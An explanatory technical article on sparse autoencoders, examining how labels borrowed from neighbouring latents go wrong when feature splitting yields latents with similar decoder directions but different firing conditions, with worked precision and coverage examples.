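# Feature Splitting and Feature Absorption as Sources of Error in Neighbour-Based Labels for Sparse Autoencoder Latents

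## Labelling a latent directly and from its neighbours

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, to break those activations into parts that a person can name. The activations are lists of numbers that a language model computes at each token (a word or a piece of a word). A single entry in these lists, called a neuron, is usually hard to describe. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so each property corresponds to a direction across many neurons.

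Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. A trained one has thousands or millions of units, called latents, which come without descriptions, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. One shortcut is to copy the description from a latent's nearest neighbours, but how far the copy can be trusted depends a good deal on how "nearest" is defined.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "starts with S", and a latent is one unit of the autoencoder. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it hard to ask whether a latent fires whenever its feature is present.

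### The encoder and the decoder

In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of latent activations $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

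The $W$s are matrices of weights, the $\mathbf{b}$s are constant offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the dataset:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latent activations multiplied by $\lambda$, so a latent that is active without improving the reconstruction increases the total. Bricken and colleagues also hold every column of $W_d$ at length one. Without that constraint, the optimiser could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every column, without making the activations any sparser. They trained such dictionaries (sets of decoder columns are usually called dictionaries) on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, in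 sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

For a single latent $i$, with encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$, the equations come down to

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i\big), \qquad \text{contribution to } \hat{\mathbf{x}}:\; f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

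The latent fires when the expression inside the ReLU is above zero. The inputs on which this happens are its firing conditions, and they don't depend on the decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$. (In a TopK design the latent must also outrank the others, but that ranking uses only encoder outputs.) If $b_i$ were lowered in a trained dictionary until latent $i$ never fired, its decoder column and the angle between that column and every other one would not change.

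Training pulls a latent's encoder and decoder vectors together, because a latent that fires on the wrong inputs adds its decoder direction where it doesn't belong. But in a replication that appears as a comment alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. His explanation is that the encoder has to detect a feature with as little interference as possible from similar features, while the decoder has to approximate the feature's own direction, regardless of interference.

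If that is right, encoder vectors should diverge most where decoder vectors are most alike, because that is where the interference is. Bricken and colleagues describe an example with three latents that respond to different kinds of base64 string (binary data written out as text). Their decoder vectors are close together, and their encoder vectors are similar but further apart, which helps to separate the three kinds of string.

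*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on autoencoders for a single subject domain, offers some evidence that latents with similar decoder vectors usually have similar encoder vectors too. It matched the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, to their closest counterparts in a new dictionary, once by decoder vector and once by encoder vector. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but a smaller group matched different counterparts in the two spaces. However, a good match across dictionaries is ideally the same latent learned twice, whereas neighbours within one dictionary are different latents, and training can favour pushing their encoders apart. The agreement therefore probably overstates what one would find between neighbours.

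### Labels from activating examples

The direct way to describe a latent is to look at what makes it fire. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the latent's activation at every token, picks out some passages, and asks a person or a language model what they have in common.

Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 a set of 49 examples per latent: the ten strongest, two from each of twelve other bands of activation, five at random, and ten showing the tokens that most activate the latent in other contexts. Without that last group, which might show "the" in a recipe, the labeller could mistake a latent for "the" in machine-learning papers for a general "the" latent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated labelling on a larger scale. They showed Llama 3.1 70b Instruct 40 activating passages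 of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.

The choice of passages changes the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and described those examples well but missed the rest of the distribution. Random sampling from a wider range covered more of what the latent does but sometimes described the top examples less well, and sampling evenly from every tenth of the activation range could produce labels too broad to be informative. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, from one of Anthropic's Claude models, fires mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. So a direct label can be wrong too, and a neighbour label inherits any errors in the neighbours' own labels.

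Cost used to be an obvious reason to skip this step, but it is now a weak one. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their set-up at $200 per million latents. The dictionaries that Anthropic trained on its Claude model have 1, 4 and 34 million latents, according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, so at that rate even the largest would cost roughly $6,800.

Other reasons have held up better. Every new layer, dictionary size and sparsity setting produces a new set of latents that someone has to describe. Many latents also fire too rarely to study. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 30% per layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% did not fire at all. These shares fell to 15% and 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data, so part of the problem is the choice of corpus. Dictionary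 size also matters, since only about 10% of latents fired fewer than 200 times in a dictionary of 16,000 for the same model.

Some latents fire often enough but have no simple pattern in their inputs. Paulo and colleagues mention one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its inputs are much harder to characterise than its effect. Latents that track something over a long stretch of text are also hard to label from 32-token passages.

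Outside language, labelling poses a different difficulty because nobody can read the examples. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on models of gene activity in single cells and had to label latents by matching their top genes against biological databases. In Geneformer, one of the two models, 41–55% of the latents in each layer had no match.

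Borrowing a label from neighbouring latents is most tempting for latents that rarely fire. These latents also have the fewest recorded activations, so the geometry of the decoder tends to be the only evidence for labelling them.

### Labels from the neighbourhood

Neighbouring latents often share a topic, which makes it attractive to label a latent from its neighbours. Using a distance based on which neurons take part in each latent's pattern, Anthropic found that the neighbours of its Golden Gate Bridge latent included latents for local landmarks such as Alcatraz and Ghirardelli Square, the Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake, the state's governor, and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in the city. If an unlabelled latent turned up in the middle of that group, "something about San Francisco" would be a sensible guess.

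Geneticists have long made guesses of this kind, which they call "guilt by association". When a gene's function is unknown, they look at genes whose activity rises and falls with it, or whose proteins interact with its own, and guess that it has a similar function. Kendiukhov applies the phrase to latents, asking whether unannotated latents belong to the same groups as annotated ones.

The details vary, but the procedure comes down to four steps:

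1. Choose a measure $s(i,j)$ of how similar two latents are.
2. Collect a neighbourhood $N(i)$ for the undescribed latent $i$. This can be its $k$ most similar labelled latents, every labelled latent above some threshold, or the labelled members of the cluster to which a clustering algorithm assigns it.
3. Combine the neighbours' labels. If the labels come from a fixed list, a weighted vote will do: $\hat{\ell}(i) = \arg\max_{\ell} \sum_{j\in N(i)} s(i,j)\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_j=\ell]$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ carries label $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. If they are free text, a person or a language model writes a phrase that fits them all.
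4. Attach the result to latent $i$.

Labelling latent $i$ from its neighbours does not involve reading any passage on which it fires. Some similarity measures use the record of when it fires, but only as counts.

The second step can fail without any obvious sign, because a search for the ten nearest latents always returns ten, however far away they are. Clusters can also be very large. Kendiukhov's algorithm divides the roughly 4,500 latents of a Geneformer layer into 6 to 12 modules of several hundred latents each, and a label shared by that many latents gives little information about when any one of them fires.

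The third step tends to produce general labels. The phrase that covers Alcatraz, the Warriors and *Vertigo* is "San Francisco", so a latent that fires only on *Vertigo* would get a label that also fits a vast amount of text on which it does not fire.

How inaccurate a borrowed label is depends on how the latent relates to the neighbour that supplied it. The standard terms for these relations are parent, child and sibling. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call one feature the parent of another, its child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. "Starts with S" is the parent of "short", because the word "short" always starts with S. "Small" is another child of "starts with S", so "short" and "small" are siblings. The same terms apply to the latents that track these features. A parent's label may be true of every input on which the child's latent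 fires and still be far too broad. A sibling's label can be wrong for every input, as when "the word *small*" is applied to a latent that fires on "short".

### What each similarity measure ignores

**Decoder cosine** is the simplest measure to compute, since it needs the weights and no text at all:

$$s_{\cos}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|},$$

which is just the dot product when the columns have length one. Bricken and colleagues used it to draw their maps of latents, with 15 neighbours per latent. It never consults the encoder. Two latents can therefore have nearly parallel decoder columns without ever firing on the same token, and nothing in the score would give this away. It measures similarity of contribution, and the step from there to similarity of firing is an assumption.

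In some dictionaries, cosine similarity also reveals very little structure. Kendiukhov reports a mean cosine of 0.0007 between pairs of decoder vectors. An average over millions of pairs could hide a few groups of similar vectors, but his two-dimensional maps showed no such groups, and he used co-activation instead.

**Conditional co-activation** asks how often latent $p$ fires, given that latent $c$ does:

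$$C(p\mid c) = \frac{\#\{\mathbf{x}: f_p(\mathbf{x})>0 \text{ and } f_c(\mathbf{x})>0\}}{\#\{\mathbf{x}: f_c(\mathbf{x})>0\}} .$$

The measure is useful for finding parents because its value changes when the two latents are swapped. If $C(p\mid c)$ is near 1 and $C(c\mid p)$ is small, $p$ looks like a parent of $c$. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a co-occurrence frequency of this sort, from 0 to 1, for each child in its "feature families". The paper shows these families as graphs with arrows that typically run from general latents to specific ones.

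Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the same condition "activation coverage" and show two ways it fails. One is that the formula ignores how often $p$ fires overall. One latent in their dictionary fires on 20% of test tokens and has no meaning they could find, yet most of the interpretable latents that fire less often had a perfect score with it, so the measure counts it as their parent.

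The formula also ignores how strongly $p$ fires. Another of their latents responds mainly to time words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". The measure assigned it three children. Two were narrower time latents, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", and it qualified because the time latent was weakly active on those tokens. Copying the parent's label to this child would describe a latent for American political parties as related to time.

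**Pointwise mutual information**, or PMI, corrects for base rates by comparing the rate at which two latents fire together with the rate one would expect if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} .$$

Kendiukhov built his modules on pointwise mutual information, counting a latent as active if it was among the 32 strongest at a given position. This measure corrects for parents that fire very often. If a child $c$ never fires without its parent $p$, then $P(p,c)=P(c)$ and the formula reduces to $-\log_2 P(p)$. A parent that fires on 20% of tokens therefore scores 2.3 bits with each such child, while one that fires on 1% scores 6.6.

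However, PMI is oversensitive for rare latents. If two latents each fire 4 times in 4 million positions and coincide once, their PMI is about 18 bits, far above that of any genuine parent in the previous paragraph, because of a single token. PMI therefore needs to be paired with a significance test, and Kendiukhov's pipeline includes one. PMI is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent.

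Both co-activation measures fail to link siblings, at least when co-activation is counted per token. No token is both "short" and "small", so two latents that track those words have a conditional co-activation of 0 and a PMI of minus infinity. They can join the same cluster only through other latents.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and counted two latents as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They compared five measures of co-occurrence: the simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi coefficients. Phi, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, gave the clusters that agreed best with those based on decoder cosine similarity. In one of their tests, the agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance.

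That is very strong evidence of agreement, but only about coarse groups. With two clusters, the split separated code and mathematics from English prose. A 256-token window measures whether latents share documents, and latents that do can still fire on entirely different words.

**Overlap of top examples** compares the inputs on which two latents are most active. With $T_i$ for the top $n$ inputs of latent $i$, the usual score is the Jaccard similarity:

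$$J(i,j) = \frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|} .$$

Kendiukhov applies the measure to each latent's top 20 genes. It ignores everything below that cut-off, so it has the same weakness as a direct label based on the strongest examples. It can also miss overlap between latents. In a large corpus with 100,000 occurrences of "short", two latents could fire on all of them with slightly different strengths and have no top-20 passage in common. This is less of a problem with genes, because the list of possible inputs is much shorter.

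### Label precision and label coverage

To tell whether a label is right about firing conditions, one has to compare two sets: the inputs $L$ that fit the label, and the inputs $A$ on which the latent fires. There are two ways for them to disagree, so it takes two numbers:

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{|L\cap A|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{label coverage} = \frac{|L\cap A|}{|A|} .$$

Label precision is the share of inputs matching the label that make the latent fire. Label coverage is the share of the latent's firings that the label accounts for.

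A hypothetical text has 1,000 words, of which 100 start with S, including 8 occurrences of "short". One latent is labelled "starts with S" and fires on exactly those 100 words. A second latent has no label and fires on 10 words: the 8 occurrences of "short" and 2 of "brief". The comparison below tests two labels for the second latent, its neighbour's and a narrower one that its own activations might have suggested.

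| Label for the second latent | Words that fit | Words on which it fires | Both | Label precision | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" (from the neighbour) | 100 | 10 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| "the word *short*" | 8 | 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Label coverage is the same in both rows. Someone who spot-checked the neighbour label by reading a few of the latent's activating examples would find mostly words in S and might well accept the label. The failure shows only when testing the words in S, 92 of which do not activate the latent.

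In the same example, the conditional co-activation of the labelled latent given the undescribed one is 8/10, and in the other direction it is 8/100. These equal the label coverage and the label precision, respectively, because the neighbour fires on exactly the inputs that its label names. A rule that accepts neighbours with a high $C(p\mid c)$ therefore selects for label coverage but sets no minimum for label precision. The PMI of the pair is $\log_2\big(0.008/(0.1\times 0.01)\big)=3$ bits, which means the two latents fire together eight times as often as they would if they were independent. The PMI alone does not show that one of the two ratios is ten times the other.

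Both numbers also depend on what counts as firing. A threshold above zero, like the one Li and colleagues used, shrinks $A$. Label precision can then only fall or stay the same, while label coverage often rises, because weak activations tend to fit the label worst. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's label would seem to fit much better with a high threshold than with a low one.

Papers use "precision" and "recall" differently depending on whether they treat the label or the latent as the classifier. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that predicts when the latent fires, so their precision corresponds to label precision and their recall to label coverage. Chanin and colleagues treat the latent as a classifier for the feature in the label, so their precision corresponds to label coverage and their recall to label precision. By their convention, the second latent in the example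 has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.08 as a detector of words in S. They write that very sparse autoencoders tend to learn "high-precision low-recall latents", meaning latents with high label coverage and low label precision.

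## How feature splitting gives neighbours one topic and different firing conditions

When researchers train a larger or sparser dictionary on the same activations, they often find several narrow latents in place of a broad one. They call this feature splitting. The narrow latents tend to keep similar decoder directions, so a search for neighbours groups them together, but they fire on different inputs. The studies of splitting did not test neighbour-based labels, so any conclusions about those labels are mostly inferred.

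### One base64 latent, then three

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, while studying latents that fire on base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, one of which failed to fire on some base64 strings for no apparent reason. A smaller dictionary of 512 latents for the same layer had only one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. Together, the three latents covered the same tokens as that single one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded to a token that encodes six spaces. They then decoded its strongest examples and found readable text, which was absent from the strongest examples of the other two. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

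The three latents also raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, except that the digits latent does little to predict more digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, which would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents from one dictionary can both split and merge to form those of the next, so splitting does not always produce a tree. Splitting can also produce many latents for a single word. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts.

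Anthropic saw the same pattern in 2024 in its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 1-million-latent dictionary had one "San Francisco" latent, the 4-million dictionary had two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. Anthropic also used decoder cosine similarity to find the neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge latent. The closest were for San Francisco landmarks, followed by Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, then tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye. Anthropic concluded that distance between decoder vectors roughly tracks how related two concepts are.

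The comparison was between the latents' topics, so it provides little information about when they fire. For example, a passage about Alcatraz usually doesn't mention Skye.

### Why the pieces point the same way

A small made-up case shows why training favours splitting. Suppose every input on some topic contributes 2 units along a shared direction $\mathbf{p}$, plus 1 unit along $\mathbf{q}_1$, $\mathbf{q}_2$ or $\mathbf{q}_3$, depending on which of three kinds it is. All four directions have length one and are at right angles. There are three obvious ways to represent the topic (the figures ignore the small amount by which the sparsity penalty shrinks activations):

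| Latents | Active per input | Sum of activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the topic | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One for the topic, three for the kinds | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three, one for each kind of input, along $2\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}_i$ | 1 | 2.24 | 0 |

A small dictionary may have only one latent for this topic. A larger one can have three, which removes the error but slightly raises the penalty. It could also have a general latent and three more for the details, but then two latents have to fire on each input, and the penalty is $0.76\lambda$ higher. Raising $\lambda$ to get a sparser dictionary widens that gap. In a TopK dictionary, the arrangement with two active latents uses two of the $k$ places instead of one.

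The three split latents have decoder columns $(2\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}_i)/\sqrt{5}$. The cosine between any two columns is 0.8, because each latent has to supply the shared direction by itself, yet no input activates two of the latents. In general, if the shared and specific parts have strengths $a$ and $b$, the cosine is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, so the more a topic's inputs have in common, the closer the split latents are.

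Bricken and colleagues offer a conjecture about why real inputs would have so much in common. Latents that fire on full stops in different contexts should all predict a space and a capital letter next, so the model probably uses similar neuron activations for all of them. The conjecture fits the base64 latents, whose predictions are nearly identical.

Suppose the topic covers 1,000 tokens of a text, and the three latents fire on separate sets of 600, 300 and 100 tokens.

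| Latent fires on | Topic's label: precision | Topic's label: coverage | A sibling's label: precision | A sibling's label: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The error depends on how one combines the neighbours' labels. Copying the nearest neighbour's label gives a sibling's label, which a single activating passage can refute. Asking a language model for a phrase that fits all the neighbours gives a label close to the topic's. The smallest latent does not fire on 900 of the 1,000 tokens which that label describes, but no activating passage would refute the label.

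Days of the week provide a real example. In the comments under *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In their dictionary of 49,152 latents, it had split into latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, along with some that fire on several days. The old latent's direction was close to the mean of the individual days' directions, as in the made-up case, where the mean of the three split columns has a cosine of 0.96 with $\mathbf{p}$. "Tuesday" would be a natural neighbour label for the Monday latent, but it would be wrong every time that latent fired.

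### Detecting a split with k-sparse probes

Chanin and colleagues found a simple split in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 105 are active per token. Two of them align with the feature "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital "L", as in "LIFT" or "Louise".

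To detect such cases systematically, they used k-sparse probing. A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that tries to predict a feature from a model's activations. A k-sparse probe may use only $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Collect activations for single-token words in a prompt that asks for each word's first letter.
2. Fit a logistic regression on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights.
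3. Fit an ordinary logistic regression on those $k$ latents alone, and compute its F1 score on held-out words. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the classifier's precision and $R$ its recall.
4. Repeat with one more latent. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count the extra latent as part of a split.

When the probe went from one latent to two, F1 jumped for "starts with L" but hardly moved for "starts with N". Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 by judgement after looking at cases like the L split, where F1 rose by between 0.05 and 0.1. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, sparser dictionaries had more splits per letter, as we would expect from the arithmetic for the made-up case.

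The test is less sensitive to narrow latents. Suppose a probe adds the three latents from the 1,000-token example one by one and fires whenever any of them does. Its precision stays at 1 while its recall rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1, so F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00. Both increases exceed the threshold. But if the last latent covered only 50 of the 1,000 tokens, it would raise F1 from 0.974 to 1, and the test would miss it. In general, the last latent has to cover at least about 6% of the topic's tokens for the test to detect it. Narrow latents are also the most likely to get a neighbour label.

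A k-sparse probe also requires a topic chosen in advance. Someone has to supply a list of words that start with L, for example, before the probe can find the latents that share them. The probe is therefore a good way to study a known topic, but it can't show which topic an undescribed latent came from.

Chanin and colleagues don't regard this kind of splitting as necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and the distinction between upper and lower case may be useful. That is fair if somebody checks what activates each latent. Labelling a latent from its neighbour skips that check, and could give latent 7657 the label "starts with lower-case l", which is wrong for every token on which it should fire. However, Chanin and colleagues found the two latents by comparing encoder vectors with a probe, not by decoder cosine, so a neighbour search might not pair them. They treat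 absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its own cases, as a separate and more serious problem.

### Finer versions of old latents, and new ones

Some latents in a larger dictionary did not split from any latent in the smaller one. For example, Anthropic found a group of earthquake latents in its two larger Claude dictionaries with no counterpart in the smallest. If neighbour labels work at all, they should work better for latents that split from an old one than for latents that represent something new, so it would help to tell the two kinds apart.

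In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called stitching. They add the contribution of a latent from a large dictionary to the output of a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplied information that the small dictionary lacked. If it rises, the small dictionary already represented that information, and the output now contains it twice. In that case, the new latent can replace the corresponding latents in the small dictionary.

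Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues classify the larger dictionary's latents by decoder cosine similarity. They call a latent "novel" if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold. Otherwise they call it a "reconstruction" latent, meaning that it reconstructs roughly what the smaller dictionary's latents did. They set the threshold at 0.7 for eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

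Bussmann and Leask had checked that threshold in their earlier post, by adding each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one separately:

| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

By this count, 43% of the latents are novel, although the post's introduction gives a figure of about 35%. A low cosine is a reliable sign of novelty, as 96% of the latents in the top row reduced the error, but a high cosine is a weaker sign of duplication, because 32% of those in the bottom row did too. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and Leask and colleagues use 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore mark a latent as novel in GPT-2 but as a version of an old one in Gemma. Anyone setting a minimum similarity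 for neighbour labels would have to choose it separately for each family of dictionaries.

Labelling latents by their nearest neighbours without a minimum cosine can give a novel latent a bad label. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its three nearest latents in the smaller dictionary are about "suggest/note/report", "surely/no doubt/probably" and "protect/security/privacy", with cosines of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. None of these is a good label. The smaller dictionary seems to lack the information, since its reconstruction error goes up by 0.59 on inputs where the "make sure" latent is active, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. Someone who used an old, labelled dictionary to label a new one would often run into cases like this.

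Some reconstruction latents have a high cosine with several latents in the smaller dictionary, and Leask and colleagues suggest that these are combinations rather than simple subdivisions. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for each of three colours and three shapes, so that two latents fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary could have one latent for each of the nine combinations, so that only one has to fire. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally strong, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just over the threshold. A similar combination of three old latents would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even though it contains nothing new.

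To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of their 49,152-latent dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby had components for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. These breakdowns are incomplete, since the second autoencoder explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. But they suggest that a neighbour label can get even the topic wrong, because the rugby latent could have neighbours that are about Ireland and not sport.

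For pairs of latents from the 768- and 1,536-latent dictionaries with a decoder cosine above 0.5, they found that decoder cosine explains 87% of the variance in how similar the latents' activations are. This is probably weaker evidence for neighbour labels than it seems, because many of these pairs, like the matches in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, are likely to be one latent learned twice. For example, two latents with a cosine of 0.99 both fire on the word "with".

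According to the post, the comparison used a "masked" cosine from Bricken and colleagues as its measure of activation similarity. This is the cosine similarity between two latents' activations, computed once on only the tokens where the first fires and once on only the tokens where the second fires, with the higher value kept. Suppose one latent fires at a constant strength on all 1,000 tokens of the topic in the earlier example, and another fires at a constant strength on only 100 of them. Their masked cosine is 1 because they agree perfectly on those 100 tokens, but the broad latent's label has a precision of 0.10 on the narrow one. A strong correlation with this measure can therefore occur alongside very poor label precision.

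### Features that need more than one direction

The made-up topic had three separate kinds of input, but some features vary continuously. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions to represent. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder has to split such a feature because each latent has only one decoder direction.

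Part of their argument is geometric. Take a feature that occupies $d$ dimensions and has strength $t$, and suppose that no more than $k$ latents may be active for it at a time, where $k$ is less than $d$. To reconstruct every value of the feature to within an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one latent at a time, the exponent is $d-1$, so halving the error doubles the bound for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere.

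Reconstructing every point on a circle to within a tenth of the radius, with only one latent active at a time, requires 32 latents spaced 11.25 degrees apart. Adjacent latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but each fires on its own small arc.

This problem disappears if two latents can be active at once, because two perpendicular axes are enough to reach every point on a circle (with a latent for each end of each axis, since activations can't be negative). But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with an L1 penalty, the axes do not minimise the loss. A point halfway between two axes, at distance 1 from the origin, needs an activation of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. Turning a spare latent towards such points therefore lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that repeating this step adds latents until every value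 of the feature is within an angle of roughly $\lambda/t$ of one of them.

It is less certain how far this applies to real dictionaries. The proof covers a single feature, spread evenly over all directions in its subspace, and assumes the best possible activations for every input. It shows that a path to lower loss exists, but not that training follows it. In a real dictionary, thousands of other features also compete for the spare latents. The proof also relies on the L1 penalty, which TopK dictionaries don't have. But Dalili and Mahdavi also tested five kinds of dictionary with 256 latents, including TopK, on a circle, a sphere and a helix, and all five spread the shapes over tens to hundreds of near-duplicate latents. So the tendency doesn't seem to depend on L1, at least when there are plenty of latents.

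### Which similarity measures find the pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for features of this kind in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They call the curved shapes "manifolds" and found that dictionaries "tile" them with latents that each respond to a limited region. For the days of the week, different latents respond most strongly to different days. For calendar years, many latents track the last digit, so they fire every ten years, while others carry information about the decade.

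The latents in this tiling overlap and partly duplicate one another. The tiling can also make neighbours of latents that fire on mostly different inputs. For example, if a latent for years that end in 4 got the label "the 1980s" from a neighbour, the label would have a precision and a coverage of 0.10 each over the twentieth century, since each latent covers ten years and they share only 1984.

Dalili and Mahdavi expect latents that share a feature to be nearly parallel, while Bhalla and colleagues argue that they need not be. Both can be right, depending on how finely the latents divide the feature and which pair is compared. If 32 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, the nearest pairs have a cosine of 0.98, but with seven latents it is 0.62. Latents on opposite sides of the circle point in opposite directions, although a component shared by all the inputs would bring them closer.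 A nearest-neighbour search is therefore likely to find the latents for adjacent regions and miss the rest.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether five similarity measures could recover such groups: decoder cosine, conditional co-activation, the Pearson correlation between activation strengths, pointwise mutual information, and couplings from an Ising model. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets. Here it gives each latent a value $s_i$ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and assigns every pattern of activity a probability:

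$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires overall. The couplings $J_{ij}$ capture how much two latents affect each other's chances of firing, given all the other latents. Two latents with a positive coupling tend to fire together, and two with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other. Plain co-activation can't link siblings that never fire on the same token, but an Ising model can, because a strong negative coupling also counts as a connection.

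Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to recover them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the latents of a manifold belong together because of when they fire rather than because of their decoder directions.

However, the comparison was very small. It used the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). These nine latents make 36 pairs, only nine of which are within a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues judged the measures by whether a plot of the similarities showed three clear blocks. The choice of latents may also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, they select latents one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each explains. If they did the same here, the selection would have favoured latents that point in different directions.

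The result shows that decoder cosine can fail, but it can't show how often. It doesn't contradict the close agreement Li and colleagues found between co-occurrence and decoder cosine, because two measures can agree about coarse groups and still disagree about which latents represent temperature.

A better similarity measure would not solve the labelling problem either. A measure that correctly groups all the weekday latents supports the label "days of the week" for each of them. For a latent that fires only on Monday, that label has a precision of about one in seven if all the days are equally common.

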